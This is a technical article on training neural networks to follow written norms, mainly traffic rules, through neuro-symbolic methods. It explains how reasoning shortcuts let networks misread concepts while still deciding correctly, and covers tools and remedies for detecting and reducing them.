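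That last result is the most attractive for norms because the engineer can replace the rule and keep the concepts. But a sum narrows down the possible digits much more than "stop" narrows down what is in a street. When Manhaeve and colleagues replaced the known sum with a third image, the network learned to read every digit as 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0.

### What exact reasoning costs

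The car has few enough concepts to check every combination by hand. But k yes-or-no concepts have 2ᵏ combinations, so 30 concepts give more than a billion. The semantic loss and DeepProbLog both depend on weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that satisfy a formula. As Marconato and colleagues note, this problem is #P-complete in general. #P is a class of counting problems, such as finding how many combinations satisfy a formula. Counting the combinations is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, and no known method is fast for every formula.

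Compiling the rule into a circuit takes most of the computation, but the computer does it only once. Evaluating the finished circuit takes time proportional to its size, which stays small for many rules because of their structure but becomes enormous for others. In the simplest experiment by Manhaeve and colleagues, preparing the circuit took 0.01 seconds per example, and evaluating it together with the network took 0.002 seconds. In the largest, a simplified poker game, these steps took 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. Manhaeve and colleagues therefore stored the circuits and reused them. Two digits have only 19 possible sums, so 19 circuits cover every pair of images.

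The car would need one circuit for "stop" and one for "go", and someone would have to recompile them whenever the rule changed. DeepProbLog needs the circuits on every drive, but with the semantic loss the engineer can discard them after training, which saves memory in the vehicle.

### Abductive learning: the rule as teacher

Abduction is reasoning backwards from an outcome to facts that would explain it. Abductive learning uses it to guess the concept labels that nobody provided. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) sets out the cycle:

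1. The network predicts the concepts in an image.
2. A reasoner checks whether these concepts and the rule yield the correct decision.
3. If they do not, the reasoner lists every combination of concepts that would.
4. It selects the combination that fits the network's prediction best.
5. The network trains on that combination as if a person had supplied it. Such a label is a pseudo-label.

In the example with 0.9 and 0.2, the network predicts a red light and no pedestrian. This already yields "stop", so abductive learning has nothing to correct. In the version that Marconato and colleagues describe, the prediction becomes its own pseudo-label, and training lowers the probability of a pedestrian, whereas the semantic loss raised it on the same image. Abductive learning does better if the street is empty, but if there is a pedestrian as well as a red light, it trains the network to miss the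 pedestrian.

The risk is greater when the network is unsure. Suppose the image shows only a red light and has the label "stop", but the extractor gives 0.1 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. Neither counts as present, so the rule yields "go" and the reasoner has to revise the extractor's output to match the label. A red light alone has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, a pedestrian alone 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and both together 0.02. The reasoner picks the most probable option, a pedestrian alone, and the network learns to report a pedestrian where there is only a red light. The semantic loss would have raised both probabilities by similar amounts, with gradients of about −2.9 and −3.2. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* points out that only one combination is correct for each image, and all the others in the list can introduce false labels.

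Choosing one explanation also has advantages. The reasoner doesn't have to add up every combination, and the rule doesn't have to be differentiable. In principle, an engineer could use an existing reasoner for defeasible deontic logic or argumentation without modifying it, provided it can search for facts that lead to a given verdict. According to Marconato and colleagues, however, training gets stuck more easily in a poor solution that small adjustments cannot improve.

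### Is compliance guaranteed?

| Technique | Where the rule acts | Is compliance guaranteed at test time? |
|---|---|---|
| CILP | Starting weights | No, unless the engineer freezes the weights |
| Semantic loss | Loss | No |
| DeepProbLog | Output layer, in training and in use | Yes, relative to the predicted concepts |
| Abductive learning | Pseudo-labels in training; the reasoner also makes the final decision | Yes, relative to the predicted concepts |

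"Relative to the predicted concepts" can mean two things, because DeepProbLog carries the probabilities through to the decision, while abductive learning in effect rounds them first. Suppose the extractor gives 0.4 for a red light and 0.4 for a pedestrian. In DeepProbLog, the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the car stops. In abductive learning, both concepts round to false, so the car goes. Both systems follow the rule exactly. DeepProbLog makes the safer decision, but an inspector who compared it with the rounded concepts would record a violation, because under the rule the car should go when there is no red light and no pedestrian.

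### A norm that is only partly written

*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) starts with a rule that, unlike the car's stopping rule, does not cover every case. A network learns the rest of the norm from the behaviour of compliant drivers.

The setting is a simulated pedestrian crossing with a traffic light. A situation consists of the car's position (stop line, crosswalk, junction or exit), the colour of the light, whether an emergency vehicle is present, the distance to the nearest pedestrian (six levels), and one of four vehicle types, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 6 × 4 = 384 situations. In each, the car can stay or advance, and the network learns a number between 0 and 1 for the degree to which each move is permitted.

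These numbers determine what is obligatory and what is permitted. Something is obligatory if it holds after every permitted move, and permitted if it holds after at least one. In Sulc's introductory example, a car waits at a red light, and the network assigns a permission of 0.6 to driving through it. The rule against driving through on red therefore holds only to degree 0.4. The loss is the shortfall from 1, which is 0.6, and training lowers the permission to about 0.03.

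In the main study, the simulated drivers followed a norm that was not given to the network. The norm always allowed waiting at the stop line. It allowed entering the crosswalk only on green, with no pedestrian closer than 3 metres and no emergency vehicle, and it forbade stopping on the crosswalk. The network was given about 1,570 moves by 300 of these drivers and one written rule: never be on the crosswalk when a pedestrian is on it. Training covered 216 situations, since Sulc left out buses and cars that had already reached the exit. About 81 of these situations never occurred in the drivers' moves. They included every green light with a pedestrian closer than 3 metres, because the simulated pedestrians crossed only on red.

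Sulc then tested the network on 2,000 new drivers, half of whom broke the norm, and repeated the whole experiment five times. The averages were as follows:

| Method | Violations caught, pedestrian on crosswalk | Violations caught, pedestrian at 1–2 m | Compliant waits wrongly flagged | Compliant drivers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit only moves seen in the demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
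| Network, demonstrations only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Same network, rule added afterwards as a filter | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Network trained with the rule and seriality | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

From demonstrations alone, the network learned that green means go and never flagged a car entering the crosswalk with a pedestrian on it. A filter that blocks whatever the written rule forbids fixed only that case. Training with the rule also affected neighbouring situations. The rule doesn't cover a pedestrian one metre away, but the network became less likely to permit entry there and caught an average of 29% of those violations. This effect is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

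The improvement for waiting cars comes from seriality, the requirement that every situation has at least one permitted move. No driver in the demonstrations ever waited at a green light, so the network had learned to treat waiting there as forbidden. When a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, the written rule also forbids entering, which leaves the car no permitted move. An obligation is whatever holds after every permitted move. If there are none, every statement counts as an obligation, and the car is obliged both to stay and to go. Seriality corresponds to axiom D, which rules out such conflicts. Once Sulc added seriality to the loss, the network could satisfy both the rule and the axiom only by permitting the wait, and it mostly learned to do so despite having no examples.

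The rule and the axiom can also work against each other. When Sulc relied on the loss alone to enforce both, the network went back to permitting the forbidden move in three of the five runs. Most of the gradient from the seriality axiom goes to the move that already has the higher permission, which at a green light was driving on. Sulc therefore also applied the rule as a mask, which sets the permission for any forbidden move to zero. The 100% in the last row of the table comes from the mask, and the loss accounts for what the network learned about situations the rule does not cover.

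Sulc presents the study as an illustration, not a benchmark, and reports that a simple lookup of demonstrated moves does as well near the training data. None of the methods learned that a car may wait at green when the pedestrian is farther away, because no driver did so and neither the rule nor seriality implies it. The network also received the light and the pedestrian's distance as facts. Sulc warns that if a camera supplied them instead, any errors in perception would become errors in the learned permissions, and that the loss would not reveal an error in the written rule.

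## Why can a system obey every rule and still misread the scene?

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as an incorrect mapping from inputs to concepts that still produces accurate labels and obeys the rules. The dashcam car has learned one if its network classifies every pedestrian as a red light.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard illustration of the danger, in which the same network is put in a driverless ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. Suppose the emergency rule is to go if no pedestrian is on the road and to stop otherwise, and a dispatcher reliably tells the system when there is an emergency.

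| What is on the road | What the network reports | Decision under the ordinary rule | Decision in an emergency | Correct decision in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |

Every decision under the ordinary rule is right. In an emergency, the decisions in the last two rows direct the ambulance at a person. The inference layer applied the new rule correctly to the concepts it received, so a log of those concepts and decisions would show no violation.

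### Why more data does not help

The obvious explanation is that the network needed more training images, or cleaner ones. Marconato and colleagues show that neither would be enough. Write f* for the correct reading of an image, which takes a picture x to the concepts that really hold, and β* for the rule, which takes concepts to a decision. The system consists of a network f and an inference layer β, where β gives the same answers as β* whenever the concepts are certain. The theory uses three assumptions:

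- Completeness: the label depends on the image only through the concepts and the rule. This fails if drivers in the training data stopped for a fallen tree and the system has no concept for trees.
- Extrapolability: each image determines exactly one combination of concepts. Thick fog would break this.
- Determinism: each combination of concepts determines exactly one label. A permission can break this, since a driver who may go may also wait.

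Training by maximum likelihood looks for the network that gives the observed labels the highest probability. Under completeness alone, a system reaches the maximum if and only if

β(f(x)) = β*(f*(x))

for practically every image x that can occur. The equation constrains the network and the rule together, as a composition, and says nothing about f separately. If β* gives the same label for two different combinations of concepts, it is easy to construct a second solution. Take the images that show only a red light, and let f report only a pedestrian for them. Leave f unchanged everywhere else. The decision is still "stop", so the likelihood is the same.

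Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Here the concept extractor is not identifiable, even though the rule is correct and the labels contain no errors. More images labelled "stop" would not help, because each one gives the same equation.

The argument assumes that the network can represent any mapping from images to concepts, so one way to mitigate the problem is to restrict the network, which can rule out some alternative mappings. The theorem also shows only that the wrong readings score as well as the right one, so a network may still happen to learn the right one.

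A related theorem by Yang and colleagues (2024), which Marconato and colleagues restate, concerns how wrong the concepts can be when at least one label that occurs allows more than one combination of them. For the car, "go" allows only one of the four combinations, but "stop" allows three. There is then always a network with no loss on the labels and an arbitrarily large loss on the concepts. The concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true concepts, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. An unlimited loss therefore means only that the network can be completely certain of a wrong reading, possibly for just some of the images.

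### Counting the wrong readings

Under all three assumptions, it is possible to count the readings that fit the training data. Suppose the car's training images include all four combinations of red light and pedestrian. A reading that fits must turn each true combination into one with the same label. "Neither" is the only combination that means "go", so it has to stay as it is. Red light only, pedestrian only and both all mean "stop", so the network can report any of these three for each of them. That gives

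1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

readings that fit every label. One is correct, and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts.

The 27 readings are not equally dangerous under the emergency rule. With 15 of them, the ambulance would drive at a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene, because "pedestrian only" or "both" is read as "red light only". Another eight avoid this error but mistake a red light alone for a scene with a pedestrian, so the ambulance waits at an empty crossing. The remaining four always lead to the right decision: the correct reading, and three that are wrong only about whether there is a red light as well as a pedestrian. Training does not pick a reading at random, so these counts are not probabilities, but they show that an engineer cannot assume a shortcut will be harmless under the next rule.

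Gaps in the data add more shortcuts. If the training images never show a red light and a pedestrian together, the network may give any output for that scene, and the number of possible readings rises from 27 to 36. In nine of these, the network detects neither, so the car drives on even under the ordinary rule.

The general formula, which Marconato and colleagues gave in 2023, is the product of nⁿ over all labels, where n is the number of concept combinations that lead to a given label. If a stop sign becomes a third reason to stop, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and the count is 7⁷ = 823,543. For the full driving dataset, which has 21 concepts and four actions, the count has more than 900 digits.

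All of these readings are deterministic, meaning that the network always reports the same concepts for the same true combination. A network could also be unsure. Given a scene that calls for a stop, it might reasonably report either a red light or a pedestrian, with equal probability. But many systems, including DeepProbLog in its usual form, treat the concepts as independent, and two independent probabilities of 0.5 give "stop" a probability of only 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. To reach 1, the network has to become certain of at least one of the two, although the labels contain no evidence about which. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes this as committing to one of several indistinguishable readings without a reason to prefer it. A red light reported with near certainty may therefore be an arbitrary choice.

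### What happened in experiments

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether networks learn shortcuts when the data are complete. One task was to say whether the number of ones among three bits was odd or even, and another was to add two handwritten digits, with every possible pair in the training set. For each method, they trained models until 30 had reached nearly perfect likelihood, then checked which concepts those models had learned. On the parity task, all the models had learned a shortcut. On the addition task, the share that had learned one was 97% for DeepProbLog, 83% for the semantic loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks.

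These results differ from those of Manhaeve and colleagues because the networks were different. In their experiment, DeepProbLog learned to read digits from their sums using a network that read each digit separately, so a pair of identical digits reveals their value. If they sum to 8, each must be 4. In the 2023 experiment, one network read both images at once and could output 1 and 7 for a pair of fours.

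The driving experiment used BDD-OIA, the dataset behind the simplified car example. Each frame has labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and for 21 concepts, such as a green light, a person or a solid line on the left. The rules linked the concepts to the actions and to each other; for instance, the car may not both stop and move forward. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on about 16,000 frames, using only the action labels, and tested it on about 4,500. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of reported items that are real with the share of real items that the system reports, on a scale of 0 to 100.

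| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels and then frozen, with the same rules on top | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The second row shows that a network could have learned much better concepts from these images, but that better concepts did not produce better decisions. Someone choosing between the two systems by their driving decisions would have picked the one that misread the scenes more often.

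However, an action score of 71.4 is far from perfect, and the formal definition of a shortcut requires the maximum likelihood. Some of the concept errors are presumably ordinary mistakes, and the annotations for left turns were poor. But two other results are hard to explain by ordinary mistakes or poor annotations. Over ten runs, the standard deviation was only 0.1 for the action score but 6.2 for the concept score, so the runs reached practically the same decisions with concepts of quite different quality. For some actions, the network also reported the same combination of concepts for every scene that called for that action, just as the car in the table above reports "red light" for all three reasons to stop.

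The experiment is three years old and used a small network on top of a pre-trained image detector, but later work has found the same problem elsewhere. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues list shortcuts in many other benchmarks, though they say it is difficult to estimate how common shortcuts are in real applications. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) still starts from the observation that systems trained only on task labels can reach near-perfect accuracy through shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for methods such as DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, a task with no deterministic shortcuts has no uncertain ones either. Eliminating the 26 deterministic shortcuts would therefore solve the whole problem, at least under the three assumptions.

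*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes another kind of shortcut, in which a network satisfies a rule trivially. This is a particular risk for norms because most are conditional. The rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" is true whenever there is no pedestrian, so a network can satisfy it on every image by never reporting a pedestrian. Labels limit this where they exist, because when the car stops, the network has to report some reason for it. But nothing prevents it on unlabelled images, where the rule is the main source of feedback.

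### Are shortcuts symmetries of the rule?

If every shortcut came from some symmetry of the rule, engineers could find shortcuts by looking for those symmetries instead of training networks and inspecting them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), by Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, develops this idea by treating the meaning of each network output as an unknown and the rules as constraints on the unknowns, as in a sudoku. The task is free of shortcuts if only one solution satisfies the constraints.

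Some shortcuts can't be found by swapping two values, for example reading every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1, and checking whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues show that a rule can be broken by every such swap and still hold when the values rotate in a longer cycle, with 1 read as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1. They also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single shortcut proves that a task is not free of them, but no known method can quickly confirm their absence for every set of rules.

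Their main tool is a group of relabellings that turn solutions into other solutions. Two shortcuts that differ only by such a relabelling are the same failure, so training and evaluation can treat them as one. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found that the definition applies one shared relabelling to every concept, which only makes sense if all concepts take values from the same set. In CLE4EVR, one of the benchmarks that Takemura and colleagues used, objects have a colour, a shape, a material and a size, and these have different numbers of possible values, so no relabelling applies to both colours and sizes.

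Adding dummy values until all the sets are the same size forces the definition to fit. On CLE4EVR, this padding leaves 90.91% of the pairs of solutions unexplained by any symmetry, but the result depends on the order in which a configuration file lists the attributes. When Xu instead gives each concept its own relabelling, the unexplained share drops to 0%, so the padding caused all of the apparent failures.

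With yes-or-no concepts, a relabelling of this kind is a list of concepts to flip. Suppose a rule requires two warning lights to agree. The allowed combinations are on-on and off-off, and flipping both lights turns each into the other, so symmetry explains the whole ambiguity. But in the car example, no flip works for the label "stop", which allows "red light only", "pedestrian only" and "both". Flipping both concepts exchanges the first two but turns "both" into "neither", which means "go". Flipping only one concept also fails. Xu proves that flips explain all the alternatives exactly when the allowed combinations form an affine coset, which is a set that can be generated from a single member by a fixed family of flips. The size of such a set is always a power of two, so the three combinations for "stop" cannot form one.

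So these symmetries explain none of the car's 26 shortcuts. Swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" does leave the rule unchanged, but that symmetry exchanges two concepts, whereas Xu's relabellings only change the values of each concept. An engineer who found no value symmetries in a traffic rule could not conclude that the rule was free of shortcuts.

Xu also studied networks that had learned to read handwritten digits from the results of arithmetic, and counted the cases where they misread the digits but still got the result right. All 94 occurred when the digits were multiplied and the product was zero. None occurred at the 48 results where, according to the theory, symmetry explains every alternative. Zero is special because when one digit is 0, the other doesn't affect the product. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, the errors moved to 7.

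This explains well where the errors occur, but their number is weaker evidence. If the networks had misread each digit independently at the observed error rate, there would have been about 6.2 of the cases Xu counts as shortcuts per run, instead of 9.4. Roughly two thirds of these cases could therefore be ordinary misreadings that happened to do no harm. The study is also a preprint on simple tasks. Still, the car's rule resembles multiplication by zero, because once there is a red light, the decision is the same with or without a pedestrian, and the label can no longer be used to check whether the network detected one. Any norm that lists several sufficient grounds for the same duty has this structure.

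### What shortcuts leave intact and what they damage

A shortcut does not reduce formal compliance or the accuracy of decisions on scenes like those in training. Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts are not an issue for someone who only wants accurate decisions that comply with the rules. This is reasonable as long as the rules and the mix of scenes stay the same. But people usually write norms down to inspect them, change them or prove something about them, and shortcuts interfere with all three.

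The system's explanations become unreliable first. If the car stops for a pedestrian but reports a red light as the reason, someone contesting the decision will check the traffic light, find that it was green, and conclude that the car stopped for no reason.

Changing the norms can also create new errors. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that has already learned to confuse pedestrians with red lights and is then given a new rule to stop at stop signs. Because stop signs and red lights lead to the same decision, the network may learn in further training to label stop signs as red lights too. The symbol "red light" would then cover three different things, and a later exception for red lights would apply to all of them.

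In formal verification, an engineer translates the network into logic and has a program prove that it satisfies some property, such as "the car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road". The program needs a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and it gets one from a trained concept extractor, which may come from another company. If that extractor never reports a pedestrian, the property holds trivially, because the car has no chance to violate it. The engineer could catch this by also checking that "pedestrian" is sometimes true. That check would not help if the extractor had swapped "pedestrian" and "red light", because "pedestrian" would then be true at every red light, and the property would still hold because the car stops there.

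## How can wrongly learned concepts be detected and corrected?

A car that classifies pedestrians as red lights still makes the right decisions on every ordinary drive, so a developer cannot find the fault by checking its decisions. The developer can examine the task before training, or compare the trained network's concepts with what the images show. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a set of test tasks with tools for both checks.

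### Counting shortcuts before training

The counting tool in rsbench, countrss, takes the rule and the combinations of concepts in the training data, and counts the readings that fit every label. Testing each reading in turn is feasible only for the smallest tasks, because two yes-or-no concepts allow 4⁴ = 256 readings and five allow 32³², a number with 49 digits. The tool therefore writes the requirement that a reading fit every label as a logical formula and uses a solver to count the formula's solutions, approximately if the task is large.

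Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrate it on images of three handwritten bits. If the rule holds only when all three bits are 1, and the training data cover every combination, six readings fit, one for each order in which a network could report the bits. Only one of the six is correct. If the rule holds when the number of ones is odd, 24 readings fit, because a network can also read any two of the bits as their opposites without changing the answer. With a single training example, the count for the odd-number rule rises to 192. The count for the all-ones rule rises to 48 if the example satisfies the rule and 336 if it does not.

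countrss assumes that each output of the network depends on only one true concept, which keeps the formula manageable. Under that assumption, the car's stopping rule has two possible readings, the correct one and one that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light". A network that can combine everything in the image has 27. A low count is therefore reassuring only if the network handles each object separately. The tool also cannot process BDD-OIA, the real driving dataset, because it does not meet the tool's technical assumptions. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* offers a complementary procedure that checks whether the rules and data leave exactly one reading, without counting the alternatives.

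### Measuring concepts after training

If people have annotated the concepts in even a small set of images, the most informative check is a confusion matrix, a table that compares the true combinations of concepts with those the network outputs. For the faulty car, the entries in the row "pedestrian only" would be in the column "red light only". Rsbench also measures concept collapse, which is 1 minus the share of possible combinations that the network ever outputs. A car that outputs "red light only" for all three reasons to stop uses two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. A car that swaps the two concepts uses all four and scores 0, so this measure would not detect the fault.

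Bortolotti and colleagues also built SDD-OIA, a synthetic version of the driving dataset made of rendered street scenes, and used it to test the ambulance scenario. They trained five kinds of system under the ordinary rules, then tested their decisions under emergency rules. The scores are F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Decisions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Decisions, emergency rules |
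|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP, a pretrained image model | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The concept bottleneck model predicts concepts, but it learns how to turn them into decisions instead of being given rules. It was also the only system with concept labels, which covered about 700 images. The last two systems don't output concepts, so the researchers used concept activation vectors to look for concepts in their internal activity, a technique that adds its own noise.

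Every system did worse under the new rules, but the concept score does not predict how much worse. The CLIP network had the lowest concept score and the smallest drop in performance. The systems differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of bad concepts. However, a high score under the old rules is a poor guide to performance under the new ones, as the ordinary network fell from first place to fourth.

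Without concept annotations, a developer can train the system several times from different starting points and compare the concepts it learns. If the resulting models make equally good decisions but differ on which scenes contain a pedestrian, the decision labels are not enough to determine what "pedestrian" means. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concept was learned correctly, because all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

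### Narrowing down the 27 readings

The car has 27 readings if its training images cover all four combinations of red light and pedestrian. Most remedies add a further requirement, and we can count how many readings meet it.

The most direct one is concept supervision, in which annotators label the concepts in some images and the loss penalises any other reading. Suppose they label the scenes that contain only a pedestrian. That combination now has one possible reading instead of three, which leaves

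1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9

readings. In three of these nine, the network still reads a scene with both a pedestrian and a red light as "red light only", and the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. Labelling both of the combinations that include a pedestrian leaves three readings, and none of them has this error. What matters is therefore which scenes the annotators choose, as well as how many.

The developer can also leave the concepts unlabelled and add emergency scenes with the correct decision, which is to stop if there is a pedestrian and otherwise to go. A reading now has to fit both rules. Starting again from 27:

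| True combination | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule | Readings that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Go | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Go | Red light only |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Pedestrian only, or both |
| Both | Stop | Stop | Pedestrian only, or both |

This leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 readings, and all four lead to the right decision under both rules. In an emergency the decision depends only on the pedestrian, so the label "stop" serves as a pedestrian label. The calculation assumes that the emergency scenes also cover all four combinations, and that the network reads an image the same way in both modes. The second assumption is reasonable if a dispatcher announces the emergency and the concept extractor never receives the message. If the emergency were detectable from the image, the extractor could learn one meaning of "red light" for ordinary drives and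 another for emergencies.

The four remaining readings differ only in whether they include a red light when a pedestrian is on the road. The developer can rule out the wrong ones by making the network's "red light" output depend only on whether there is a red light, and its "pedestrian" output only on whether there is a pedestrian. The first two rows of the table then require the "red light" output to be off without a red light and on with one. A scene with only a pedestrian must therefore be read without a red light, and the only such reading in the third row is "pedestrian only". This fixes the "pedestrian" output too, so the network has to read a scene with both as "both", and only the correct reading remains.

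The restriction is so effective because it rules out the fault by assumption. If pedestrians cannot affect the output for red lights, they cannot be misclassified as red lights. This would cut the 27 readings to one without any emergency scenes. In practice, a developer can only approximate the restriction, by using an object detector to cut out each object and classifying the pieces separately. If nothing determines which output goes with which kind of object, the swapped reading is also consistent with the ordinary rule, and the emergency scenes eliminate it.

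### Remedies without concept labels

A reconstruction penalty requires a second network to rebuild the image from the concepts. If the extractor gives two different kinds of scene the same reading, the second network cannot rebuild both, so each combination needs its own reading. For the car, "neither" stays fixed and the other three combinations can only swap with each other, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible readings, including the one that swaps pedestrians and red lights. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues consider the method impractical for real street scenes because the developer would first have to separate each pedestrian from the background.

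Contrastive learning has a similar effect and is easier to train. It pushes the network to give the same concepts to slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images. The alterations must not change the concepts, so a crop cannot remove a pedestrian, for example. There is no proof that this method reduces the number of shortcuts. There is also no such proof for an entropy term, which rewards the network for using all combinations of concepts about equally often over a batch of images. The term adds little computation and discourages a network from reporting "red light" for everything, but a network that swaps two concepts satisfies it just as well.

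Smoothing keeps the network from becoming certain of any combination of concepts. This rules out confident misreadings but permits an even mixture of two readings that both yield the right label. In abductive learning, a reasoner supplies the missing concept labels. Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that the risk of a shortcut falls if the reasoner treats all explanations of a label as equally close to the network's guess, although the reasoner may still choose the wrong explanation.

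How the rules and the network are joined may also matter. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* encodes rules and constraints together in one matrix, and Takemura and Inoue call such choices critical, based on their experiments. This is compatible with the theory, under which all the usual architectures share the same deterministic shortcuts, because an architecture can make training less likely to end in a shortcut without removing it.

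### Editing the rules and adding tasks

A developer can add constraints to the rules so that fewer interpretations of the concepts satisfy them. Marconato and colleagues suggest stating that a light cannot be red and green at once. A network that reports a pedestrian as a red light then breaks this constraint if the training data include a scene where a pedestrian steps out while the light is green. For norms, this works best when the added constraints state facts about the world, since a developer has no authority to change a traffic law to train a network. Even these constraints need careful wording, because a junction can show a red light for one lane and a green one for another.

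Training on several tasks, as with the ambulance, is a more general form of the same idea. How much it helps depends on the tasks. In an example from the overview, a network classifies each handwritten digit separately and is trained on only two pairs, 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and 3 and 2 with the sum 5. Also asking which digit in each pair is larger still leaves wrong readings. Marconato and colleagues state that asking for the product as well as the sum leaves only the correct one. That seems to be a mistake, because neither operation depends on order. A network that reads 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 2 and 2 as 3 still gets both sums and both products right. Only all three questions together determine the digits. Symmetries like this are easy to overlook, which is a good reason to run a counting tool on every new set of tasks.

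### A few labelled examples per concept

With prototypes, the developer labels only a handful of examples of each concept. The network represents these examples as points in a space of learned features, and their average is the concept's prototype. The network assigns concepts to a new image according to how close it lies to each prototype, and training pulls the labelled examples towards their own prototypes. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) shows that this greatly reduces the number of deterministic shortcuts if the images of each concept form separate clusters. According to Marconato and colleagues, the number falls to what full concept supervision would achieve. Images of coloured shapes plausibly form such clusters, but images of obstacles may not, because "obstacle" covers anything from a fallen tree to a parked lorry.

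The overview compares the remedies as follows.

| Remedy | Extra annotation | Proven to reduce the count | Result on BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept supervision | Yes | Yes | Shortcuts remain |
| Prototypes | A little | Yes | Shortcuts remain |
| Several tasks | Yes, for the decisions | Yes | Not tested |
| Separate processing of objects | No | Yes | Not tested |
| Reconstruction | No | Yes | Not tested |
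| Abductive learning | No | No | Shortcuts remain |
| Entropy term | No | No | Shortcuts remain |
| Editing the rules, smoothing, contrastive learning | No | No | Not tested |

Concept supervision and prototypes eliminated all shortcuts on simpler benchmarks with digits, coloured shapes and rendered objects. On BDD-OIA, *Right for the Right Reasons* reports significantly better concepts from very few labels, but no method has eliminated shortcuts there. Even the extractor that Marconato and colleagues trained directly on concept labels in 2023 made many mistakes. A large share of these were probably ordinary errors of perception, which no extra rule can correct. Labelling examples of every combination of concepts is also infeasible, because 21 yes-or-no concepts can be combined in about two million ways, even if many of these never occur on a road.

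Foundation models, large networks pretrained on very broad data, could supply the labels more cheaply, but they sometimes get basic visual concepts wrong. Developers also cannot apply every remedy at once, because some conflict. For example, smoothing pushes the network towards uncertain predictions, while concept supervision and reconstruction require definite ones.

If an annotated sample shows that the network has cleanly swapped two concepts, the developer can simply exchange their names. Renaming does not work when the network has merged the concepts, because a single output that fires for both pedestrians and red lights does not distinguish between them.

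### Making the network admit what it does not know

When shortcuts remain after all practical remedies have been tried, the network can at least be made less confident about the concepts they affect. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) does this by training several concept extractors one after another. Each must produce correct decisions, but training also rewards it for predicting different concepts from the others. One extractor might label every pedestrian as a red light, and the next might label every red light as a pedestrian. The system averages their outputs, which makes it uncertain about both concepts but leaves it confident about green lights, on which the extractors agree.

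Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right. In one experiment, a network learned to add the digits 0 to 4 from pairs chosen so that only the meaning of 0 was certain. BEARS reduced the calibration error of DeepProbLog's concepts from 69% to 37%, and from 87% to 38% on pairs outside the training set. It was uncertain about every digit except 0, as it should have been. On BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced the error from 84% to 58% for all concepts taken jointly, and from 75% to 14% for the concepts that decide between driving on and stopping.

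A joint error of 58% is still large. Good calibration does not make the concepts correct, but it shows a developer where labels are most needed. On a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues started with ten labelled examples and had the system request labels for the objects where its predictions were least certain. After 50 requests, concept accuracy exceeded 90% with BEARS. It levelled off at around 75% when they chose objects at random or used DeepProbLog's own confidence.

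Training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors, though five to ten were enough in these experiments. A successor from 2026, NeSyDM by van Krieken and colleagues, needs only one extractor. It uses a diffusion model, which starts with all concepts hidden and fills them in step by step, so that each can depend on those already filled in. It can therefore represent that there is a pedestrian or a red light while leaving open which, something a network with independent concepts cannot do. According to the 2026 overview, NeSyDM matches or improves on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

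### Exceptions as training data

The ambulance example shows that a body of norms can help fix the meanings of its own terms. A rule that lists several grounds for the same duty does not distinguish between them, but an exception that applies to only one ground sets it apart from the others. A network trained on a whole traffic code, including its exceptions, should therefore have fewer shortcuts than one trained on the stopping rule alone.

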